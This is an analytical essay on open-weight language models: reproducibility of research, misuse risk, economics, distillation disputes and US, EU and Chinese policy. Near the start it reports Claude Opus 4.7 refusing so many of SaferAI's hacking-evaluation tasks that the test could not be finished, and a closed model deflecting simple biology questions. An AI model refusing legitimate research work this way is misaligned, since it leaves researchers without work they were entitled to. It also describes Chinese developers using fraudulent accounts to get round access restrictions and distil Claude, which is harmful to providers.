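Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of SaferAI's hacking tasks that the group could not complete its test of that model. A closed model's safeguards block safety researchers as well as attackers unless the provider can tell them apart. Semafor's commentator similarly complains that Anthropic's Fable passes even simple biology questions to a weaker model. Biologists with legitimate questions therefore have a reason to prefer open weights even if they don't want to repeat other people's experiments.

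Some safety research also requires published weights, including part of the work of the Model Transparency team at AISI, which warned of a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

It is hard to say whether attackers or defenders gain more. Defenders have to repair every flaw and get everyone to install the repair, while an attacker needs only one flaw that someone has left unrepaired. This favours attackers in the first months after a release. But defenders do better in those months if they have already had the strongest closed models for some time, which is the purpose of giving such models to vetted organisations first.

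### Which research the misuse objection affects

Much of the research that depends on published weights uses models far weaker than the best downloadable ones. For example, the Qwen model in the contamination studies has 7 billion weights, and the largest Pythia model has 12 billion. Publishing another model of that kind adds almost no risk today, because an attacker would choose GLM-5.3 instead. The misuse objection is therefore weak for this research, provided that the model has no unusual dangerous skill.

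Much the same is true of many retired closed models. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by about four to eight months in general ability, and providers usually keep a model in service for longer than that. By the time Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5, after 16 months, there were probably better models to download, so publishing its weights would give attackers little they did not already have. A provider would still have to test each model first, because the average lag may not hold for any one skill. It would also have to leave out the newer safeguards it uses on its servers, because attackers could study those to defeat them.

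The objection is much stronger for research on the newest abilities. Studying how the best closed models build exploits requires access to their internal activity, and releasing those models would add the most risk. Researchers would have to wait only a few months for an open model with the same ability, which is short by the standards of academic publishing. But findings about the open model may not hold for the closed one, and safety researchers may need the answer before the ability spreads. For these questions, giving researchers access without publishing the weights seems better, even though the developer controls who gets it.

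Researchers can now study GLM-5.3 without adding to the risk, since nobody can withdraw its weights. They can look for the memorised code that Irregular noticed, or test whether a proposed safeguard survives modification. This work is useful, but it would be a bad reason to release the next such model, because that would help attackers as well as researchers.

*Beyond the Binary*, a policy paper from February 2026, favours openness where developers can manage the risk, combined with stronger safeguards and spending on society's ability to withstand misuse. Marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available, is a reasonable guide to which models can be released at a given time, but it depends on what other developers do. Old closed models look safe to publish largely because Z.ai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek have already released the weights of strong models. If those companies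 stopped while closed models kept improving, a model retired two years from now could be well ahead of anything an attacker could download.

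## What releasing weights costs companies and countries

Whether developers keep releasing strong models depends partly on money. A developer that releases its weights gives away the product of its most expensive work, and the more it spent on training, the more a rival saves by downloading them. High training costs therefore make scientists want the weights but also give companies a reason to withhold them, even when nobody could misuse the model.

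### How rivals gain from a release

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a final training run and expects to sell 100 trillion tokens before the model is out of date. It has to earn $1 per million tokens, on top of its running costs, to recover that money. Final runs seem to use only about a tenth to a quarter of a developer's research computing, so recovering the cost of all that computing would take $4 to $10 per million tokens. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them, rent GPUs and profitably sell access at any price above the running costs.

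When a model's weights are released, competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. But hosts' prices can still differ widely. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to competing hosts of six open-weight models. For one small Llama model, the most expensive host charged 8.8 times as much as the cheapest. Expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not predict accuracy.

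That finding should worry researchers who rent access to models they can't run themselves. In a small test of multi-step mathematics, eleven hosts' copies of the same 70-billion-weight Llama model scored from 40% to 75%. In a larger test, one host's copy did about as well as the others on knowledge questions but far worse on multi-step reasoning. The results of a study done this way, like Hung's, may therefore partly reflect the host. When He and colleagues repeated their measurements over 43 days, some hosts dropped out and a few became less accurate.

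Price competition hurts some AI companies more than others. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places the pressure mainly on the model itself rather than on the services that companies sell around it. It cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek. A company that earns most of its income by selling access to a model is badly exposed to such a price gap.

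Closed models have so far kept much of their business. *State of AI* (2026) analysed usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, and found that demand responded only weakly to price. Developers still used closed models for high-value work, and used open ones for cheap, high-volume work. This is fairly good evidence, because OpenRouter's users can switch models more easily than most customers. But the study dates from January, and by August American businesses were starting to turn to Chinese models (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*).

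### What followers can skip

A release also helps companies that train their own models. They can start from the published weights and pay only for post-training or distillation, much as the Light-R1 project started from a Qwen model. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* calls this a free-rider benefit. Its scenarios project that a frontier run will cost $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while the cost of a good-enough model will fall towards $5 million.

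There is little direct evidence of how much followers gain. One researcher studied GPT-3 and the models that copied it, and estimated how much sooner two of them would have been finished if OpenAI had published its training code. EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX, its model with 20 billion weights, about two months sooner (plausibly one to six months), and Meta would have finished OPT about two weeks sooner (one to six weeks). These are one person's guesses from the history of each project, but the difference makes sense because Meta had experienced engineers who could write such code quickly, while EleutherAI relied on volunteers.

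The same researcher thought that publishing weights did little to help the leading developers, who were short of computing power and skilled staff and had no use for an older model. That was probably true of models like GPT-3, but it is less clear today, when a group with a good pretrained model can add step-by-step reasoning fairly cheaply. Even so, a developer that releases weights without its data and training code withholds much of what a serious competitor would need to build the next model.

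### Imitation without the weights

Rivals can still learn from a model with private weights by training on its answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this with Claude, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly bought it from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once.

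MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which is useful material for training a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

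Anthropic said it had traced each campaign to a company with high confidence, using internet addresses, payment and account patterns, and in some cases reports from other firms. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. OpenAI made a similar accusation, telling a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, Just Security reports. According to the Manhattan Institute, the National Security Agency and other American agencies warned in September of industrial-scale distillation by Chinese firms. All of these accusers have an interest in portraying Chinese developers as copying, but so many separate accusations are unlikely to be baseless.

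The count of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models improved. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges far outnumber DeepSeek's 150,000, but Light-R1 had needed only about half that many examples to match a DeepSeek model in one mathematics competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. If he is right, a company that withholds its weights protects a lead of a few months and prevents other hosts from selling the same model for less.

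Rivals can copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Distillation doesn't help scientists check a published finding about Claude, because the distilled model is a different one, so keeping weights secret restricts scientists more than the rivals it is meant to stop.

### The spread of Chinese open-weight models

Chinese developers now supply most of the open-weight models that people download. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in summer 2025. Other counts also put Chinese models ahead, but by different margins. The second row of the table comes from Hugging Face's spring report, as cited by the Manhattan Institute, and the third from *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026),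 published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body.

| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of about 1,500 language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Share of Hugging Face downloads, February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Hugging Face downloads in 2026, as reported in August | 2.045 billion (Alibaba's Qwen alone) | 418 million (Google), 227 million (Meta) |

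Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported a larger figure for Qwen, 3 billion downloads in six months, and compared it with the Hugging Face figures for Google and Meta. According to CCPIT, the 3 billion is a running total across all platforms, so the comparison mixes two measures. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen still had nearly five times as many downloads as Google.

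Download counts measure use only roughly. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests that fetch the same small model again and again. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts once. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. But they found the same shift toward Chinese models in other data. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of the text that open models processed rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. By February 2026, 69% of new models that people adapted from open ones were based on Qwen.

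Small models are also the ones most researchers can afford to run. Qwen accounts for over a fifth of the single-family papers that Dunivin counted for 2026, so a lot of science now depends on the release policy of one company, Alibaba in Hangzhou.

### Why companies publish weights anyway

Most companies that publish weights make their money from something else. Nvidia sells GPUs, and the Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that many small builders need chips in far more places than a handful of closed developers do. It also argues that Meta's open Llama models undercut closed rivals without hurting Meta's advertising business. Alibaba rents out computing power and offers Qwen through its cloud to businesses in markets such as Southeast Asia and Africa. A customer there may well start with the free weights and end up paying Alibaba to run them.

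Companies without such a business often release weights because their models are behind the frontier. A little-known developer whose model is six months behind would struggle to charge frontier prices, but free weights can win it users and a reputation. Investors may cover the cost in the meantime. Nolan reports that DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion in August.

Governments weigh the release of weights differently from companies, because a country can gain influence from models that earn their developers nothing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which free weights and low prices attract users around the world, whose work on the models leads to better versions, which attract more users. Permissive licences also help attract users. Among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese releases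 carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. It also notes that some of this year's largest American open releases are built on Chinese models.

When an American company publishes its weights, Chinese competitors get them too. But Chinese developers now have strong open models, so they gain less from an American release than they would have in 2023, and the United States loses influence if its companies release none. The Manhattan Institute therefore proposes giving American developers the antitrust protection they want, so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation, provided that they publish capable models on a predictable schedule after independent safety tests. It says these developers now keep even their older models closed, partly for fear of distillation.

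### The July 2026 letter

On 22 July 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, replied that restrictions could protect the largest companies from competition.

Two days later Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The first 25 companies to sign included Nvidia and Meta but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), and Anthropic was the only frontier developer that had declined to sign, according to Axios (*Anthropic's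 lonely island*, 2026).

The signatories' case is mainly economic. They write that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models "without training one from scratch". They also argue that outsiders can find and fix faults in models they can examine, and that closed models can fail in ways nobody outside will notice. They concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them. They defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want lawmakers to deal separately with unlawful copying. OpenAI signed even though it had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms.

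The companies cite training costs in the letter as a reason why customers should not have to pay for training twice, but they do not mention checking published results. None of them promises to release anything, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, could all sign without opening their best models. The companies define open weights as models that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run. This definition does not include the training data, though they do ask the government to invest in shared datasets.

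Amodei replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never wanted a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". Anthropic instead supports tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from universities. Amodei disagreed with the signatories on whether open weights generally help defenders more than attackers. In biology especially, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing a defence would take years.

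The Hindustan Times objects that these remedies favour whoever already owns the computing power. That fairly describes who would gain, but safety tests that exempt weaker models would leave nearly all the open-weight models that scientists use unaffected, and would not lead to the release of Claude's weights.

### Whether releases will last

James Betker welcomes open weights but doubts that companies will keep releasing them. In *Open Weight Durability* (September 2026), Betker argues that releases almost certainly do not pay for themselves at any company that makes them. Betker attributes them to temporary conditions: overinvestment in AI, OpenAI and Anthropic's lead over everyone else, the prestige of openness, and light regulation. If a Chinese developer overtook Claude and GPT, Betker expects it would stop publishing its weights.

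Betker's main example is Meta, which promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead. Betker also discounts the common argument that companies benefit when volunteers build software for their models. This was true a few years ago, but most models, including closed ones, now run in the same software, so a company that publishes weights gains no particular advantage from the volunteers' work.

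Much of this is a prediction about motives, and one company's changes of course are weak evidence for it. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 even though it had reported beating the best American models at finding security flaws, but that is one skill, and Z.ai was still behind overall. OpenAI's record fits Betker's argument better, since its gpt-oss models were weaker than the closed models it was selling at the time. No developer that clearly leads the field has published its best model, so the prediction remains untested in the most important case.

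Betker thinks companies that sell computing power are the most durable source of open models, because Nvidia, for example, gains whenever there is something new to run on its GPUs. That is plausible, but such companies gain most from models that use a lot of computing, and they have no particular reason to publish the small models, old versions and extra training runs that researchers need. Nvidia published the training code for Megatron, an early language model, but not the weights. This encouraged people to train their own models on its chips.

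### What science can rely on

If Alibaba stopped releasing models, researchers could still rerun the contamination experiments on their copies of Qwen2.5, but research on later models would be at risk. If Betker is right, open developers could stop releasing strong models just when they catch up with closed developers.

Companies also have much less reason to publish training data than weights. Releasing weights brings in users and helps sell chips or cloud services, while releasing data and training code mostly helps other developers. Judging by the estimates for GPT-NeoX, small competitors would gain the most. So even if companies keep releasing weights for years, most releases will probably come without the materials that researchers need to search a model's training text or test how it was made.

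Those materials come mainly from organisations that do not depend on selling models. Ai2 (2026) announced in August that Hugging Face was roughly tripling Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes, about 350 times the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, to hold datasets and models with many checkpoints. But non-commercial developers have much less money, and their models are smaller. Even IFM's model has less than a seventh as many weights as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

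This makes the most important abilities the hardest for scientists to explain. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests in which Irregular found it reconstructing code from memory, but only Z.ai can search the model's training text to find out which of the flaws appeared there.

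## How developers, conferences and governments decide

Scientists can ask for a model's weights, but developers choose what to release, conferences and journals set conditions for publication, and governments regulate models or fund them. The reasons they have given for their decisions indicate how much each values reproducibility.

### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist on matters such as reproducibility and ethics, and rejects papers without one before review (NeurIPS, 2026).

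NeurIPS requires authors who present a new model to provide some way to reproduce their results, but publishing the weights is only one of the options in its checklist guidelines. Authors can give other researchers access to the model, by releasing a checkpoint or hosting it online, or they can explain how to rebuild it, for example from an open dataset. Developers of closed models may limit access to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to verify the results.

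Hosted access is the weakest route because the guidelines set no minimum duration for it. A paper on Codex could have met the condition in 2022, but in March 2023 most researchers would have lost the means to check it. NeurIPS could fix much of this by asking authors how long access will last and who has promised it.

The handbook also contains a code of ethics, which gives reasons both for and against releasing weights. It requires authors to supply enough information for others to reproduce their results, and lists code, data, weights and a description of the computing needed for training as ways to do so. But it also asks authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards that control their use, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. Developers can enforce such a code on a hosted model, but nobody can enforce it once people have downloaded the weights.

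File size is also a practical obstacle, because NeurIPS limits each paper's supplementary files to 100 megabytes. One of Parra's small models, with about 124 million weights, would take up about 250 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Authors who want reviewers to run even a model of this size have to host it elsewhere, at a link that does not identify them.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the leading conferences on language technology. Reviewers for its shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, score each paper on whether another group could run the same experiment and get roughly the same results, but they do not have to run anything themselves. Authors complete a checklist here as well, and a "no" is not in itself grounds for rejection. A good score therefore means that the materials look complete, but Angermeir and colleagues found that only five of the 18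 studies that looked complete were usable.

ACL Rolling Review has a firmer rule about comparisons with closed models. Reviewers often complain that a paper leaves out the newest commercial system. Under the guidelines, they should now request that comparison only if it bears directly on the paper's claim, because the closed model may have been trained on the test questions and outsiders know so little about it. The guidelines also reject the assumption that scientific questions can be studied only with the best models. Reviewers may still object when a paper tests a few small models and draws conclusions about language models in general.

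This rule protects authors who work only with open models, but it doesn't help readers of a paper that relies on a closed one. The ACL's publication ethics policy encourages researchers who need language models to choose open ones, but sets no penalty for choosing closed ones. Michaelov and colleagues want a stricter rule for closed models. The closest ACL Rolling Review comes to it is an item that lets reviewers criticise authors for not explaining why they chose their models.

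### A journal that made an exception

In the best-known decision by a journal, Nature published a paper in May 2024 on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting how proteins and other molecules fit together, without the code or the weights. Nature normally requires authors to share code that is central to a paper. Researchers could use the program only through a website that limited daily predictions.

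More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest, mainly because they could not test or build on the result. Nature defended itself in an editorial, arguing that journals should also publish work from private companies, which might otherwise never go through peer review. Google DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and that November it did so and offered the weights to academics who applied for them.

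The demand for reproducibility plainly changed Google DeepMind's decision about AlphaFold 3. The change came after publication, under public pressure, and gave scientists access on request rather than a download for everyone. The same may not happen with commercial language models, because Google DeepMind wanted scientists to use AlphaFold 3 and wanted the prestige of a paper in Nature, while the developers of the leading chatbots mostly publish their own reports and don't need a journal's approval.

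Medical journals have concentrated on record-keeping. TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline published in Nature Medicine in January 2025, asks medical researchers to state which language model and version they used. This information would have spared Angermeir and colleagues from guessing which version of GPT-4 a study had tested, but that version would still have been unavailable.

### Public money for fully open models

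Funding bodies have used the argument from cost most directly. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia announced that they would contribute $75 million and $77 million respectively to a project in which Ai2 builds fully open models for science. The NSF said that building and studying powerful models had become too expensive for university laboratories and researchers on federal grants. This is the third step of the argument for publishing weights, but the NSF responded by helping to fund new models that anyone could study, rather than asking companies to open theirs.

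The two contributions total less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of Grok 4's final training run. They also have to cover Ai2's development experiments, which took more than four-fifths of the computing for Olmo 3. Public money on this scale can pay for many models the size of Olmo 3 but not for a frontier model.

A Swiss project was somewhat larger. In September 2025 two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, two fully open models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained the models on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than a thousand languages, on the centre's own supercomputer. The developers presented Apertus as a blueprint for trustworthy and independent AI, and stressed that they had respected Swiss data protection and copyright law and the transparency rules of the European Union (EU). They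 also published the data and recipes, so other groups can check their results in ways that Llama's or Qwen's weights do not allow. National independence seems to have mattered to the project at least as much as making such checks possible.

### Three releases and the reasons for them

Companies rarely mention reproducibility when they explain a release. When OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it said that the models would help smaller organisations and emerging markets that could not afford or adopt its commercial products, and that it wanted the world to build on open models made in the United States. It also said that it had not trained the models to tidy up the reasoning they write out before an answer, so that researchers could study ways of monitoring it. That reason concerns new research rather than checking OpenAI's own claims. OpenAI kept the training data private.

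DeepSeek gave a more scientific reason for releasing R1 and six smaller models in January 2025. The paper's abstract says the company was opening them to support the research community, but the release left out the training data and settings. The year before, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer that openness was more a matter of culture than of business, and that it earned a company respect and attracted talented people.

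Peer review then led DeepSeek to disclose more than it had when it released R1. Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025, making R1 the first major language model to pass peer review at a leading journal. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added technical details, including the kinds of data it had used. The reviewers could not make the company publish the data itself, but it evidently wanted the publication enough to answer their questions.

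Ai2 said the main purpose of its first Olmo model, released in February 2024, was to help researchers check and understand language models. It argued in the accompanying paper that the most powerful models had become closed as their commercial importance grew, and that researchers need details of training data and development to study models' biases and risks scientifically. Ai2 therefore released the data, code and checkpoints along with the weights.

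| Release | Main reasons the developer gave | What outsiders could not get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, 2025 | Wider access, American leadership, research on monitoring | Training data and training code |
| DeepSeek's R1, 2025 | Support for the research community | Training data and full settings |
| Ai2's first Olmo, 2024 | Scientific study of language models | Nothing essential |

How a developer makes money is a better guide to what it releases than the reasons it gives. DeepSeek named researchers as the beneficiaries of its release but withheld what they needed to test its method. OpenAI and DeepSeek compete with companies that could use their data, while Ai2 does not sell models. The OPT team at Meta, which had cited the cost of replication, is the exception among large companies.

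### The US government's changing position

The US government first studied open weights in detail after President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult experts and make recommendations. On 30 July 2024 the department reported that it saw no need at the time to restrict companies from making key components of powerful AI systems widely available, according to Fortune (2024). It recommended that the government keep gathering evidence on the risks so that it could act if they grew. The department said one benefit of openness was that groups with fewer resources could take part in AI research. Such participation includes reproducing results, though the department focused mainly on risk, competition and innovation.

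Two years later, in June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme under which the government can examine certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August, officials told AI companies in a closed meeting at the White House that the resulting framework would not cover open-weight models, including those from Chinese developers, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

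Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the framework applies only to closed American models that reach the state of the art on hacking tests. The White House has not published the text, and these accounts come from unnamed people who knew about the meeting. Officials did not answer CNN's request for comment for *Open vs. closed* (2026), so their reason for leaving out open models is uncertain. One likely reason is that a voluntary review can work with companies in California that want good relations with Washington, while Chinese developers have little incentive to take part.

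Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the same week that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and warned that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours. The government could later extend the framework to open models, which are now exempt, according to sources in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

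The exemption does not amount to active support either. Two weeks after the meeting, the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security that did not include open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

The exemption is convenient for scientists because no federal review delays the models they can download. But nobody involved is reported to have given research as a reason for it, so researchers would have no special grounds to object if the government ended it.

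### Congress and Chinese models

Members of Congress have mostly treated open weights as a matter of competition with China. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to find out what keeps people from adopting American open models and to help remove those barriers. It was introduced on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026), and a House subcommittee passed it five days later.

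The summary from the sponsor's office, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), gives competition with China, security and consumer protection as the reasons for the bill. The Commerce Department would have to assess leading models from adversary countries for censorship, accuracy, data security and weapons-related dangers, and publish comparisons with American ones. Scientists could use those comparisons, but the bill's main test for a "qualified" model is who made it. An American open-weight model with secret training data could presumably qualify, while a fully open one from Beijing, such as Puro-2B, could not. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called this a double standard in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. That description of the bill is fair, though Beijing has an interest in the spread of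 Chinese models.

A harsher proposal came on 20 November, when the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen compared Chinese models with Huawei telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions to remove. They argued that a model is harder to trace than that equipment because anyone can download, adapt and rename it.

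In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen accepted that American firms might choose the Chinese models for their ability, price and flexibility (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). The November report adds that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches them on price and performance.

US lawmakers have made 12 recommendations, including banning Chinese models from federal computer systems and work on federal contracts, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The government had already banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies. Businesses are also likely to move away from Chinese models. Cursor told congressional committees that it would explore phasing them out, Mint's *Chinese AI models powered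 SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports.

The effect on research would depend on what lawmakers chose to ban. Universities mostly receive federal research money as grants, which a ban covering only contract work might not affect. But private organisations run most of the US national laboratories under federal contracts, and Frontier, the supercomputer on which Ai2 generated training data, is a federal system. Researchers there might lose the use of Qwen, and could not then rerun the random-reward experiments on the model that produced the surprising result.

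The committees warn that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests may miss. That warning is a reason for a research exemption, because checking whether it is true requires close study of the weights, which government laboratories are well placed to do.

None of this is law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. The two chairmen will hand over their committees in January, and bills that have not passed by then will lapse.

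### The European Union's lighter rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts providers of open models from some of its duties for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Providers must normally write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties do not apply to a provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and information about its design and use. Lawmakers justified the exemption by saying that open models contribute to research, innovation and economic growth.

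The preamble also notes that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the text a model learned from, which is why open providers must still publish the summary. But the summary describes the main collections of data in general terms, so it would not have helped Wu and colleagues find out whether particular competition questions were in Qwen's training text.

The exemption does not cover models that carry systemic risk. The law presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model has to test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, even if the weights are public. The European Commission can also put a model trained with less computation in this group because of its capabilities.

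Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, examine a model itself or through independent experts, restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. METR and other invited evaluators have no such legal right of access to closed models. But the Commission may use its access only to check that providers obey the law or to investigate systemic risks, so it does not help a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment. Withdrawal orders also work much better against closed models, because the Commission can stop companies from offering an open-weight model in Europe but cannot remove copies from private computers.

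### China's support and its conditions

The Chinese government has encouraged open models more than any other government, for reasons that have little to do with checking results. The two House committees say the State Council, China's cabinet, wants an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes it as an institution for spreading Chinese AI abroad.

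The Chinese government does not have a single policy on open models. President Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without conditions, while the planning ministry has linked sharing to systems for legal compliance. The national standards body has begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing models. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

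Researchers abroad could therefore lose access to future models for political reasons that the developers do not control, as well as for the commercial reasons that Betker describes. The risk extends well beyond laboratories that chose Qwen themselves. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Singapore's flagship model builds on Qwen, and that a government-funded Japanese model turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3.

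### Proposed compromises

Several proposals are meant to give the public some open models without forcing companies to publish everything. The Manhattan Institute's plan would give developers antitrust protection in exchange for releasing independently tested models on a schedule. Developers would value the protection because antitrust law makes rivals wary of sharing information about their customers. The schedule would give defenders time to prepare and let researchers know when to expect a model.

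This would help people check published results only if companies released the models used to produce them. OpenAI could meet such a condition by training a separate open model every year, like gpt-oss, and never releasing GPT-4o. Scientists would have another useful model, but the biomedical papers that used GPT-4o would be no easier to check. A release schedule that listed retired models by version would do more to make published results reproducible. Retired models would also usually pass the risk tests more easily.

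The House committees propose a national open-weight initiative, with public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training, according to Mint. Lawful access presumably means that developers would permit some distillation. The initiative would give American researchers an alternative to Qwen. Like the NSF's funding for Ai2, it would create new models rather than open existing ones. Scientists would gain most if it also required developers to publish the training data.

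Other lawmakers are more concerned with guarding weights. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would give CAISI $100 million a year to evaluate AI systems and set voluntary standards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would also have government auditors examine how well developers protect their weights, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Lawmakers could guard weights and still allow some to be published if they separated models by risk, as the safety tests Amodei proposes would do.

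### Two models under the same rules

Suppose a group of American universities trains a model with 30 billion weights on 5.5 trillion tokens, the number used for Olmo 3 32B, and wants to publish a paper about it. Training takes six operations per weight per token, or about 10²⁴ in total. At the price of computing in Olmo 3's final run, that would cost a little over $2 million. Suppose also that a large American company trains a frontier model on the scale of Grok 4, using 5 × 10²⁶ operations at a cost of about $490 million, and writes a paper on how the model reasons.

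| Question | Research model, 30 billion weights | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Does it meet the NeurIPS condition? | Yes, with released weights or a full recipe | Yes, with hosted access alone |
| Could another group retrain it? | Yes, with about $2 million and the published data | Only a few companies and governments |
| Would releasing the weights help attackers? | Hardly, since stronger models are already available | Possibly a great deal |
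| Would the release cost the developer sales? | No | Yes |
| What does EU law require if the weights are public? | A copyright policy and a summary of the training content | All duties, including risk tests |
| Does the US review framework cover it? | No | Yes if it is closed and among the best at hacking |

NeurIPS treats the universities' paper and the company's almost alike, which is odd because outsiders could check the universities' results far more easily. The universities can publish everything, and a national computing centre could retrain their model if a result mattered enough. The company can satisfy the conference with an API that it may switch off 16 months later. Its paper needs published weights more, because nobody outside could ever rebuild the model, but every other consideration weighs against the company publishing them.

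Legal thresholds follow the same pattern. The research model used a tenth of the computing at which EU law presumes systemic risk, and the frontier model used 50 times that amount. By the same formula, Apertus, the largest Swiss model, used about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is also below the EU threshold. An American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set a higher threshold, covering only systems that cost more than $100 million to train at cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The research model is far below both figures.

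That bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, which no developer can do for copies that other people have downloaded. The US review framework instead favors releasing weights. If the accounts of the August meeting are right, the company would be expected to show its closed model to the government for up to 30 days before release, but could publish the same model's weights without any review. That makes little sense as a safety rule, because nobody can undo the release of weights. A company with a $490 million model has strong commercial reasons not to avoid review this way, but a developer that earns its money elsewhere might.

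If the universities in the example trained their model further on finding security flaws, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, it could become much more dangerous with barely any change in the count of operations. It would still fall below an automatic threshold, and only a test of what the model can do would detect the added danger. If a university in Beijing had trained the original model, with the same data, weights and code public, NeurIPS and the EU would apply the same rules to it, but the House committees would keep it off federal computers in the United States.
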